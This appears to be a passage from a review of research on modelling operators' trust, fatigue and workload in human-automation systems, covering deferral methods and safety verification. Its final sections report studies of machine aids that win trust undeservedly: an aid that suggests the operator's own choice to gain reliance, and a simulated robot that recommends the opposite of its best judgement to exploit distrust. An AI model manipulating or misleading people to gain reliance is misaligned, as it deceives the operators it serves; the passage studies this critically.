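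Researchers also need a first judgement for every case. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one before showing the advice. Making a first judgement is extra work for the operator and may change how they use the advice, as it seems to have done for the physicians in the skin-disease experiment. A less intrusive method is to withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases. Nadia would match the machine's answer 80% of the time when it is hidden and 90% when she sees it, so the advice halves their disagreement from 20% to 10%. This is the same result as before, provided the advice never leads her to abandon an answer she already shares with the machine.

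Two other measures are how often operators check the evidence and how quickly they respond. Checking is easy to record when it requires a separate action, such as opening another display. Response time is harder to interpret because an operator who accepts advice quickly may trust it, be in a hurry, or have an easy case. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* says that people usually decide faster with a system they trust. But *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) found no significant link between decision times and reported trust among 53 people who looked for soldiers in images.

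### Several causes of the same behaviour

An operator may switch to the machine's answer without trusting it if they lack confidence in their own judgement or are too busy to defend it. Modellers call this an identification problem, because different combinations of hidden states would produce the same data.

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator's preference for automation is their trust minus their self-confidence. An operator with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6 has the same preference, 0.2, as one with trust of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.3. A researcher can therefore infer only the difference between trust and self-confidence from watching operators switch the automation on and off, however long the observation lasts.

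Practical constraints can also lead people to rely on automation they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they distrusted AI's answers but still relied on it. One explained that AI was the only option when they were stuck at 2 a.m. A model that inferred trust from how often this student used AI would overestimate it.

Researchers can separate the possible causes by changing one at a time.

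| Possible cause of acceptance | What the researcher changes | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement | Withholds advice in random cases | The operator gives the same answers anyway |
| Trust | Changes the system's reliability and lets the operator see the results | Acceptance follows reliability |
| Workload | Adds or removes a second task | Acceptance rises when there is more to do |
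| Low self-confidence | Shows the operator that their own answers are better than they thought | Acceptance falls |

Making a system less reliable to change an operator's trust may also increase workload, because the operator has more to check. Researchers can test for this by asking operators about workload and other states, and by combining changes, such as high and low reliability with and without a second task. Even then, the results show how much each cause matters on average, and a system cannot use them to determine why one operator accepted a particular output.

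### Brain activity, skin conductance and eye movement

Sensors can record continuously, without the operator having to answer questions. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, measured electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Their participants imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector and said whether they trusted each of its reports. The analysis covered 45 people and two blocks of trials, one in which the detector was always right and one in which it was right half the time.

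A classifier identified the block from one-second stretches of data with about 71% accuracy when it used the same 12 signal features for everyone, and 79% when it used features chosen for each person. Accuracy with the common features ranged from 55% for one person to almost 100% for another.

These figures do not show that the method works for new people. Akash and colleagues chose the 12 features using data from 33 participants and got 73% accuracy on the other 12 participants, so the choice of features carried over. But they trained a separate classifier on each person's own data. The one-second stretches also overlapped by half, and the data were split at random, so many test stretches overlapped with training stretches. This probably raised the measured accuracy.

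It is also unclear whether the classifier detected trust. Akash and colleagues labelled every moment with the reliable detector "trust" and every moment with the faulty one "distrust", whatever the person felt. They based these labels on an online experiment in which people generally trusted the reliable detector and distrusted the faulty one. For each participant, though, the labels also matched the order of the blocks, so the classifier could have detected growing tiredness or a gradual change in the sensors instead. Half of the participants may have had the blocks in the opposite order, but that does not rule out these explanations when each person has their own classifier.

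*PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, reports similar accuracies for other signals.

| Data used to predict trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Muscle activity | 70.4% |
| Heart activity | 77.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% |
| All three signals | 78.5% |
| Performance on the task, without sensors | 73.1% |
| All three signals and performance | 81.1% |

Adding the sensors improved prediction by only eight points over performance alone. Harder tasks also increased both trust and mental load in this study, so the signals may have reflected load rather than trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* links lower skin conductance to lower load and higher trust. In the robot study, however, trust was highest when load was highest. A classifier trained in one setting could therefore misclassify trust in the other.

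*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) reports the satellite experiment, which avoided Akash and colleagues' labelling problem by comparing EEG with people's own trust ratings. Ten people supervised four versions of an automated system, each on a different day, while 62 electrodes recorded their EEG. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also tracked changes over time and 0.36 for one that treated each moment separately.

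A correlation of 0.60 means the predictions accounted for about 36% of the variation in ratings. Qin and colleagues trained and tested the model on different trials from the same people. The training data included trials from the same days as the test trials, so the model might have partly learned to recognise each day's recording. The model also used EEG from later in a trial to estimate trust earlier on, which a system could not do while the operator was working. Qin and colleagues note that a version using only past data is possible, but their reported results do not come from it.

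Predictions from ratings and behaviour can depend just as heavily on information about the individual. Fer and colleagues' best model explained about 70% of the variation in trust ratings over several sessions. This fell to 61% when they removed the participant's identity, and to 52% when they instead removed the participant's first trust rating. Because the same people appeared in the training and test data, even these lower figures may overstate how well the model would work for someone new.

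The equipment also has practical drawbacks. Akash and colleagues had to clean the skin, apply electrode cream and ask participants to keep their hands still on the desk, which an operator who needs both hands for the job could not do. They also excluded three of their 48 participants because of abnormal EEG recordings.

Eye tracking records what operators look at without occupying their hands. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* proposes using it to recognise when operators trust a system too much or too little, since distrust makes people check the system's information and excessive trust makes them less watchful. But operators may also look away because another task needs attention, so gaze is better evidence of whether they checked something than of why they didn't.

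### Modelling trust, risk and workload separately

A model can reduce the identification problem by combining behaviour with ratings of several hidden states. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) does this with data from 16 people in a driving simulator. Participants could switch the car's automated steering and speed control on or off. They did not know that the automation would never make a mistake. Construction zones along the route made driving more demanding.

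At some red lights and stop signs, the simulation paused and participants rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100. The model updates each of these states every second. For trust, the equation is:

*T*(*k* + 1) = *a* × *T*(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* sets how much of the current trust carries over, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* allows for a steady rise or fall. Risk and workload have their own versions of the equation. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below its own threshold, or workload is above its own threshold. The model is a hybrid because the three states vary continuously while the automation is either on or off. Each driver's model has 12 numbers, which Jeevanandam and Jain estimated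 from that driver's data alone.

For 9 of the 16 drivers, the typical error was at most 10 points out of 100 for each of the three states. For 13 drivers, the model also correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. The count of 13 overstates the model's success, because for three of those drivers no threshold was crossed, so the model predicted that they would never change modes. For one of the three, that constant prediction was right 90% of the time.

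A harder test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven drivers whose data the model had fitted well on all measures.

| Driver | Reliance matched when fitted to the whole drive | Reliance predicted in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 41% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 6 | 89% | 100% |
| 9 | 87% | 67% |
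| 12 | 84% | 36% |
| 15 | 89% | 88% |

The predictions were over 80% accurate for four drivers, and the model predicted all three of Driver 3's takeovers. For two others, it was wrong more often than right. Only Driver 6's model also had errors within 10 points for all three states. These seven drivers were the easiest to model, so the results for all 16 would probably have been worse.

The drivers also differed in how quickly their states changed. Among the nine whose ratings the model fitted well, *a* varied most for perceived risk and least for trust, where it was close to 1. When the model updates every second, a change in trust takes 69 seconds to fade by half if *a* is 0.99, but only about seven if it is 0.90. On average, construction zones lowered trust and raised both perceived risk and workload.

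The fitted thresholds suggest that trust influenced reliance for nine drivers, perceived risk for five and workload for one, with some drivers counted twice. The split between trust and perceived risk is uncertain because construction zones tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk together, so either could explain why a driver took over there. Separating them would require events that mainly affect one of them, such as automation errors on an otherwise easy road. Workload might also have mattered more if participants had had a second task.

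The participants wore heart, skin-conductance and brain sensors as well as eye-tracking glasses, but Jeevanandam and Jain did not analyse those data in this paper. The model still depends on asking drivers how they feel, and on their answers varying enough to learn from. Driver 1's workload ratings did not change during the first half of the drive, so the model could not predict how they would change in the second. A system that learns about its operator during a quiet shift could likewise fail to predict what the operator will do in an emergency.

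## What goes wrong when a design assumes an average, unchanging operator?

Estimating an operator's state during a shift is difficult, so designers often model the operator with a single number, such as an average accuracy or error rate. An average is good enough for predicting how many mistakes a workforce will make in a year, but designers can't use it to tell whether the person on duty is currently more accurate than the machine, which learning to defer depends on. They also can't use it to tell how likely one person is to miss several errors in a row, which safety verification can depend on.

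### Deciding who handles a case

In learning to defer, a classifier answers the cases the system keeps, and a second component, the rejector, picks the cases to pass to a human expert. Training aims to make the final answer wrong as rarely as possible:

expected error = P(system keeps the case and the machine is wrong) + P(system defers the case and the expert is wrong)

The rule that minimises this error is to defer a case when the expert is more likely than the machine to get it right.

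The system has to learn both probabilities from past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's widely used 2020 method adds "defer" to the ordinary answers. Training raises the score for "defer" on cases like those the expert got right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that the ideal scores are proportional to the probabilities that the expert and each ordinary answer are right, so choosing the highest score reproduces the ideal rule. But if an engineer pools training records from the whole working day, the system learns the expert's average accuracy over that day.

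Suppose the machine is right 85% of the time. The expert is right 92% of the time when fresh and 76% when tired, and sees half of the cases in each state.

| Who decides | Accuracy while the expert is fresh | Accuracy while the expert is tired | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the machine | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always the expert | 92% | 76% | 84% |
| The expert when fresh, otherwise the machine | 92% | 85% | 88.5% |

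A rule based only on the expert's 84% average never defers to the expert, because the machine's 85% is higher, so it scores 85%. A rule that takes the expert's state into account scores 88.5%, because it defers during the half of the time when the expert is better than the machine.

Drift in the expert's accuracy matters only if it changes whether the expert or the machine is better, which Mou and colleagues call a "temporal crossing". The system should defer a case to this expert even when they are tired if the machine has a 60% chance of being right, and should keep the case even when the expert is fresh if that chance is 95%. The right choice depends on the expert's state only when the machine's chance lies between 76% and 92%, the expert's accuracy when tired and when fresh. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking an expert who is always better or always worse than the machine brings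 no benefit.

The 88.5% score also depends on the system always detecting correctly whether the expert is tired. If it is right 71% of the time, which is how accurately Akash and colleagues' common EEG classifier detected trust, it scores about 86.2%. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, acting on its classifications gives worse results than never deferring.

### Following an expert through a session

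Mou and colleagues built two deferral systems that allow for drift in an expert's performance. One learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session, so it can learn that an expert is usually worse on the fortieth case than on the fourth. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, and also tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. Once deployed, it receives this feedback only for cases it has deferred to the expert.

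The main test used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 photographs of ten kinds of object in sequence. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session, and nine of those workers had failed the dataset's attention checks. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 and simulated experts whose accuracy followed each worker's recorded curve. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the cases it kept.

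| | Worker who collapsed late in the session | Worker with a temporary lapse | Worker with a milder decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system, ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 3.3 points over the standard system, and the version with separate scores for each position did about equally well. But the network kept roughly 90% or more of its gain even without feedback about the expert. The expert followed the same curve in training and testing, so the network had mostly learned when the expert's performance would change. Each worker's curve came from a single session, so nobody knows whether the first worker's curve would collapse at the same point on another day.

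Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' actual answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. This is a useful check on the simulation because real answers depend on how hard each photograph is, which the simulated experts ignored. But the curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the replay doesn't test the system on new behaviour.

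In a more demanding test, the simulated expert's accuracy fell by 15 points for five cases, without warning. During those cases, the network's advantage over the standard system shrank to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 points for the three workers. Feedback helped more than before, but still added at most 0.6 points.

In a second experiment, the system passed chest X-rays to a simulated radiologist whose performance varied over a working week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts tended to differ more from the final, corrected versions as the day went on. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the range of accuracy recorded for real radiologists, from 69.5% to 88.5%. At that size, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they enlarged it, multiplying the changes within each day by six for one group of trainees and by three for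 another. With the enlarged drift, following the expert raised the average AUROC from about 0.79 to 0.84 in the first group and from 0.77 to 0.81 in the second. (AUROC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it.)

Mou and colleagues describe the enlarged curves as a stress test. For a designer, the fact that they had to enlarge the drift may matter more than the gain that followed, because it suggests that ordinary fatigue will often not change whether the machine or the radiologist is the better choice. A third experiment, on abusive tweets, used invented curves and found gains of 0.9 to 1.4 points with the recurrent network. All three experiments simulated the drift during training. The shape of the drift came from people in two of them, but nobody worked with the system in any of the three.

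A system that adapts can also get stuck. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it receives no more feedback and cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. Operators in Gao and Lee's model can get stuck in the same way after they stop using automation.

### When deferring causes the fatigue

In Mou and colleagues' experiments, the expert's fatigue follows a fixed schedule, regardless of how many cases the system sends. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume instead that each deferred case adds to the expert's fatigue. Under that assumption, the ideal rule for a single case is not ideal for a whole shift, because deferring a case now makes the expert less useful later.

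In a hypothetical shift of 100 cases, easy and hard cases alternate. The machine is right on 88% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. The expert is right on 92% of the first 20 cases they receive, whether easy or hard, and on 76% after that. A system that assigns each case to whichever is more accurate at that point sends the expert the first 20 cases, ten of which are easy, and after that only the hard ones. The expected number of right answers is 84.0. Sending the expert only hard cases from the start raises it to 85.2, because none of the expert's first 20 cases are then easy ones, which the machine handles nearly as well.

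Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, learns this kind of restraint by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many strategies in simulation and keeps those that score well. It chooses whether to defer each case to the expert based on the case itself and the number already deferred. The designer sets limits on the share of cases deferred. The simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve, and recover completely before the next session.

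Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on a set of images in 100 categories, training and testing each method on the same kind of expert. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between machine and expert. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 points when the expert stayed accurate, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. Tracking fatigue therefore helped more when there was more fatigue, as expected from the worked example.

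The simulation was also favourable to FALCON. In the main experiment on these images, the experts' accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50%, while the machine was right about 65% of the time. An expert with a heavy workload was therefore almost certain to become less accurate than the machine. Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder curve taken from real readers of mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but they applied the curve to a simulated expert reading images of colon tissue. They acknowledge that their model ignores how hard cases probably tire people more than easy ones.

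### Learning while experts come and go

Both of those systems learn before anyone uses them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns during use, while experts become available or unavailable and their skills change. After each case, the system gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right, so it does not learn what experts it didn't consult would have said.

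A system in this position has to experiment, because otherwise it might never consult an expert who has improved. Dang and colleagues' method usually takes the option with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random. Under certain assumptions, they prove that its regret after *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). Regret is the difference between the method's total losses and those of the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight. The guaranteed average loss per case therefore approaches that of the best fixed strategy, but halving the guaranteed gap takes eight times as many cases.

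The guarantee offers limited protection against drift because it compares the system with a single fixed rule. That rule can account for an expert's tiredness only if the information given to the system reveals it. A system could therefore meet the guarantee and still perform much worse than one that knew each expert's condition.

Dang and colleagues tested the method on drift using three simulated experts and 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each expert began with perfect accuracy in two categories and guessed in the other two, then gradually lost accuracy in the first pair and gained it in the second. The system's accuracy rose during the drift, and it mostly consulted experts on articles they could classify. At the exploration rate they used, however, the system would choose at random for about 6,100 of the articles, including half of the first 400. Its options include the possible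 answers as well as the experts, so a random choice sometimes produces an answer with no basis, which does little harm when sorting news but would be unacceptable in a hospital.

In their only test with human answers, Dang and colleagues combined CIFAR-10H labels into three "experts", added noise that reduced each one's accuracy to about 44%, and kept the experts fixed, so the test did not involve drift. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a simple rule that consulted a random expert whenever the machine was unsure. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10H answers, but the worker behind each "expert" can change from one photograph to the next. An expert assembled this way cannot get tired, so even a test on real answers can leave out the changes that people go through.

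### Deferring to someone new

A system trained with one group of experts may have to work with someone outside that group. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one using a small set of that person's past decisions. This resembles the hierarchical models that use data from all operators to improve the estimate for each one. In tests on traffic signs and skin lesions, the method was most useful when experts differed widely.

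Later methods need less data. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few of an expert's past decisions to predict the expert's answers to many other cases, then trains the deferral system on those predictions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes EA-L2D, a Bayesian method that also adapts to a new expert from a small sample and does not require experts to label the whole training set.

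A small sample gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. If a new expert was right in 17 of 20 past cases, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 62% to 97%. That is too wide to tell whether they are better than a machine that is right 85% of the time.

These methods also assume that the new expert will keep performing as they did in the sampled decisions. Someone who supplies 20 decisions at nine in the morning may perform differently by five. In Zhang and colleagues' test with unfamiliar experts who tired rapidly, the population method scored 64.4 and EA-L2D scored 62.3 on the same averaged measure of accuracy. A simpler method that did not adapt to individuals scored 67.5, and FALCON scored 71.7. *Learning to Defer to a Population* identifies experts who change after training as the natural next problem.

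### The operator in a safety proof

Engineers use safety verification to find out whether a system can reach a dangerous state, or how likely it is to do so. To include an operator, they describe the person as a set of states, with rules or probabilities for moving between those states. Software called a model checker then explores every sequence of events the model allows.

In a very small example model, an operator is alert at the start of a two-hour shift and has a 30% chance of becoming tired after the first hour. An alert operator misses 20% of the machine's errors and a tired one misses 90%. The machine makes one error an hour, and the engineer wants the probability that the operator misses both errors to be below 10%.

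| Operator in the second hour | Probability | Misses the first error | Misses the second error | Probability of this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still alert | 70% | 20% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Tired | 30% | 20% | 90% | 5.4% |

The total is 8.2%, so the design passes. A model checker does the same calculation for models with too many sequences to list by hand.

Many of the formal models that Wang and Pinto surveyed start from a task rather than a mental state. An engineer breaks an activity, such as preparing to land, into smaller and smaller actions, then adds standard types of human error and checks whether any of them can lead to a violation of the safety requirements. Other models represent the operator's thinking, so errors arise from that thinking instead of from a list the engineer supplies. These models are more complex and therefore harder to verify.

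Some models compare the machine's real state with what the operator believes it to be. A mismatch is called mode confusion, and it has contributed to aviation incidents. Software can search for events that would cause mode confusion, such as an autopilot changing mode without a command from the pilot. But the result depends on an accurate description of what the pilot believes, which Wang and Pinto say is still difficult to obtain. Using one description for all pilots also ignores differences in how they understand the autopilot.

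Simplifying the operator keeps the calculation manageable. An operator with four levels of attention, five of trust and three of workload has 60 possible states. A machine with 10,000 states brings the total to 600,000, and a second operator of the same kind brings it to 36 million. Checking only part of the model can limit the work. Wang and Pinto describe an air traffic project that took one scenario from a simulator and used a model checker to examine every variation close to it. Replacing the operator with a single average error rate saves much more work, but it can change the result.

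### Human reliability analysis

Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries were assigning error rates to people long before model checkers could include such rates. In human reliability analysis, an analyst breaks a job into steps and gives each step a probability of error, as they would for a piece of equipment. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in a 1983 handbook, produces these probabilities for a risk assessment of the whole plant. Analysts adjust them for conditions such as stress or poor training.

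Suppose an operator overlooks a warning one time in 100, and a colleague fails to notice the omission one time in ten. An analyst can multiply the two rates to conclude that one warning in 1,000 goes unnoticed, but only if the two failures are independent. If both people are exhausted at the end of the same night shift, they are more likely to fail together.

Not all of these methods assume an unchanging operator. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model has four modes of control, from long-term planning down to "scrambled", in which the operator acts more or less at random. An operator can move between modes depending on how much time is left, whether the last action worked and how many goals they are pursuing at once.

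### What averaging hides

In the two-hour model, every operator started the shift alert. If instead 70% of operators miss 20% of machine errors throughout the shift and the other 30% miss 90%, the average miss rate is 41% (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9).

If the machine makes two errors in one operator's shift, calculating from the average miss rate gives a 17% chance that the operator will miss both (0.41 × 0.41). The true figure is 27% (0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.9²). The difference grows with the number of errors.

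| Errors in one shift | Operator misses all of them, according to the average | Operator misses all of them, in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 17% | 27% |
| 3 | 7% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% |

With ten errors, the average understates the risk by a factor of nearly 800. It correctly predicts the expected number of missed errors, 4.1 out of ten, but it implies that the misses are spread evenly over all shifts, when they are concentrated in the shifts of a minority of operators.

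An operator who misses the first error is probably one of the 30%, so their chance of missing the second is 66% rather than 41%. THERP has a correction for this dependence. When an analyst judges that one failure makes the next much more likely, the method sets the probability of the second halfway between its original value and certainty. Here that gives about 70%, which is close to the correct 66%. However, an average miss rate does not show the dependence, so the analyst has to recognise it and judge its strength by other means.

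Any lasting difference in miss rate between operators raises the probability that one operator misses both of two errors, whether or not operators fall into distinct types. That probability is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in miss rate between operators. A state that lasts across both errors, such as tiredness after a bad night's sleep, also raises it, even if all operators are equally good in the long run.

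If two operators chosen at random check the same output independently, the average miss rate correctly predicts that both will miss an error 17% of the time. Having one person check twice gives less protection, as does pairing people who are likely to be in the same state, such as two colleagues at the end of a double shift.

### Ranges and worst cases

An engineer who doesn't know how operators differ can calculate a range, instead of a single figure, for the probability that one operator misses both of two errors. The table shows how the result depends on what the engineer knows, assuming each operator's miss rate stays the same throughout the shift.

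| What the engineer knows | Probability of missing both errors |
|---|---|
| The average miss rate is 41% | 17% to 41% |
| The average is 41%, and every operator misses between 20% and 90% | 17% to 27% |
| Every operator misses between 20% and 90%, but the average is unknown | 4% to 81% |

Assuming identical operators gives a figure of 17%, the lowest value consistent with an average of 41%. An engineer who uses it chooses the most optimistic possibility, usually without meaning to. If the requirement were that operators miss both errors in fewer than 20% of shifts, the design would pass on the average alone, but the ranges would show that it might fail.

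Model checkers can perform this kind of calculation on larger models. The engineer sets limits on some of the operator's choices or probabilities without fixing them, and the software finds the highest and lowest probability of failure within those limits. If even the highest is acceptable, the design is safe for every operator within the limits. However, Wang and Pinto compared formal human models in 2023 and found that the models generally lacked support for uncertainty.

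A worst case can also be too pessimistic to use. An upper limit of 81% would rule out most designs, even if hardly any operators miss 90% of errors. The engineer can then collect data to narrow the range, or change the design so that safety depends less on one person. The limits also need evidence from the least attentive operators in their worst hours, when researchers have the fewest observations. A proof that assumes nobody misses more than 90% of errors does not apply to an operator who has stopped checking for them.

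## Can a system that models its operator improve reliance?

Engineers can build a system that adapts to each operator instead of designing for an average or worst-case one. The system estimates the operator's trust, workload or other hidden states, and uses the estimate to choose what to show or recommend. It then updates the estimate based on the operator's response and chooses again, a process control engineers call a closed loop.

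Such a system should lead operators to reject more wrong output without also rejecting more correct output. Making them reject more output overall is easy, but often harmful. Ruth, the operator in the first worked example, accepts outputs at random. If she accepted 80% of them instead of 90%, she would reject 10 more wrong outputs in 1,000 cases, but also 90 more correct ones.

### Varying how much the interface shows

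In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a closed loop around a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is like a hidden Markov model, except that the system also chooses an action at each step and tries to maximize its total reward over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Participants searched 15 buildings per simulated mission, and half of all buildings contained gunmen. Before entering each one, they chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot inspected each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this figure.

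The POMDP had four main parts:

- **Hidden states:** the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high
- **Observations:** whether the participant accepted the recommendation, and how long they took to decide
- **Actions:** showing only the robot's report and recommendation (low transparency), adding a bar with the danger level from its sensors (medium), or also adding seven thermal images from inside the building (high)
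- **Reward:** a penalty for time lost through the choice of armour and another for time spent deciding, with an adjustable weight on each

The model also took account of the current recommendation and whether the previous one had been right, but the system could not control these.

Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people, who each completed one mission at each level of transparency. In the fitted model, people with high trust accept 98% of recommendations and people with low trust reject more than 99%. The system starts with an estimated 87% probability that a person's trust is high. A single rejection lowers this to 13%, assuming trust has not changed in the meantime. "Trust" in this model therefore means little more than accepting the latest recommendation. The system would estimate low trust even for a participant who rejected a recommendation because the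 thermal images showed it was wrong.

The researchers then tested three adaptive policies, which weighted the two penalties differently, in two experiments with 100 and 97 people. Always showing the images led to the best choices of armour but slow decisions. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, so none beat the best fixed design on either. One of them produced better choices than fixed medium transparency, but slower decisions. A designer can therefore use the weights to trade accuracy against speed.

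The time penalties explain why the images helped. The table shows the average search time for someone who has only the robot's recommendation.

| Robot recommends | Chance of gunmen | Light armour | Heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 70% | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

Heavy armour is the better choice whatever the robot recommends. Participants could do better only with more evidence about the building, not by adjusting their trust. A fixed rule that showed the images only when the robot recommended light armour might also have worked well, because participants lose 20 seconds by accepting that recommendation when it is wrong, compared with 4 seconds for a wrong recommendation of heavy armour. Akash and colleagues did not test such a rule.

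### Robots that plan around trust

Some robots adapt their actions as well as what they show. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that cleared a table while a person watched and could intervene. An ordinary robot took the most valuable object, a glass, first. The trust-aware robot used a POMDP to predict when people would intervene, so it began with the low-risk bottles and left the glass until last. With this robot, participants in a 20-person test intervened 71% less often for the glass than with the ordinary robot, and never for a can. In an online version, the reductions were 31% for the glass and 54% for the can.

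This result comes from human participants, but the comparison robot was a weak baseline. A designer who knew that people worry most about the glass could program that robot to take it last, without estimating anyone's trust.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) compared several robots in an experiment with 79 people. One robot always behaved as observers would expect, even when this was inefficient. The trust-aware robot could use more efficient but more surprising plans once people trusted it. Its average cost, including the time people spent monitoring it, was 156, compared with 3,170 for the predictable robot, though trust in it grew slightly more slowly. A stronger comparison would be a robot with a fixed schedule that behaves predictably for the first few rounds and then switches to the more efficient plans.

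Bhat and colleagues built a simulated drone that used estimates of each participant's trust to choose its recommendations. Participants searched 100 houses and decided whether to send in an armoured vehicle before a soldier entered. The vehicle protected the soldier but took about ten seconds to deploy. After each house, participants rated their trust, and the drone re-estimated the four numbers in that person's Beta model. Its planning model treated trust of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the person would accept the recommendation and a 30% chance that they would do the opposite.

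The model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, all 45 participants worked with the trust-aware drone, so the experiment had no comparison group and cannot show whether planning around trust led to better decisions.

### Winning trust without earning it

A system that benefits from being trusted may learn to win trust in ways that do not make it more useful. *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes an aid deliberately designed to do something close to this. An operator picks a task for a search team, the aid suggests a task, and the operator either switches or keeps their own choice. The aid uses a model based on decision field theory to predict whether the operator will rely on it. If so, it suggests the best task. Otherwise, it suggests the task it predicts the operator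 has already picked, because the model assumes that agreement improves the operator's opinion of the aid.

Heintzman and Williams tested the aid only in simulation. The choices came from a dataset of people picking between gambles without any aid, and the model simulated the operators' reliance. On average, this reliance was 3% to 28% higher than with an aid that always suggested the best task, depending on the settings. The assumption that agreement builds reliance already made this result likely. Heintzman and Williams did not report whether the operators' final choices improved. The aid could also gain reliance by agreeing with poor choices, so some of the increase was undeserved.

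A robot may also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that was rewarded only for task results. Their simulated person tended to do the opposite of what the robot recommended when trust was low. If the robot's information favours sending the armoured vehicle but the person's trust is only 0.2, an honest recommendation gives a 20% chance that they send it, while the opposite recommendation gives an 80% chance. To earn its reward, the robot may therefore recommend the opposite of what it calculates to be best.

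This behaviour also depends on the assumption about how people respond. Suppose someone who distrusts the robot uses their own judgement instead, and is right 70% of the time. With trust of 0.2, an honest recommendation leads to the right choice 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) and a misleading one only 56%, so the robot would have no reason to mislead this person.

Rewarding a robot only for gaining trust can worsen performance on the task, according to earlier work cited in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). Guo, Shi and Yang instead keep the task reward and add a bonus for gaining trust, and this bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The robot then has a reason to give honest advice early, when it has the most to gain from being trusted later. *Reward Shaping* uses another method to encourage trust with as little loss of task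 performance as possible. The robot earns a bonus when a chosen quantity rises and loses it when the quantity falls.

Bhat and colleagues' drone also had a shrinking bonus, which was still 71% of its initial size halfway through the mission. The drone earned it whenever following its recommendation turned out better than doing the opposite. This ties the bonus to performance, but advice that usually turns out right is not always the best advice. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a threat, which would injure someone and lose 10 points unless the vehicle is sent, and sending the vehicle loses 1 point. Advice not to send it would turn out right 70% of the time, but following that advice would lose 3 points on average, compared with 1 for sending the vehicle.

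| Recommendation | Average cost if followed | How often it turns out right |
|---|---|---|
| Send the vehicle | 1 point | 30% |
| Go straight in | 3 points | 70% |

Sending the vehicle is the better advice, but it will usually look unnecessary afterwards. If the bonus for a recommendation that turns out right is more than 5 points, the drone scores higher by recommending that the soldier go straight in. The operator will see a drone that is usually right and may trust it more, although following its advice loses three times as many points on average. Judging each recommendation by the information available at the time, instead of by how it turned out, would remove this incentive.

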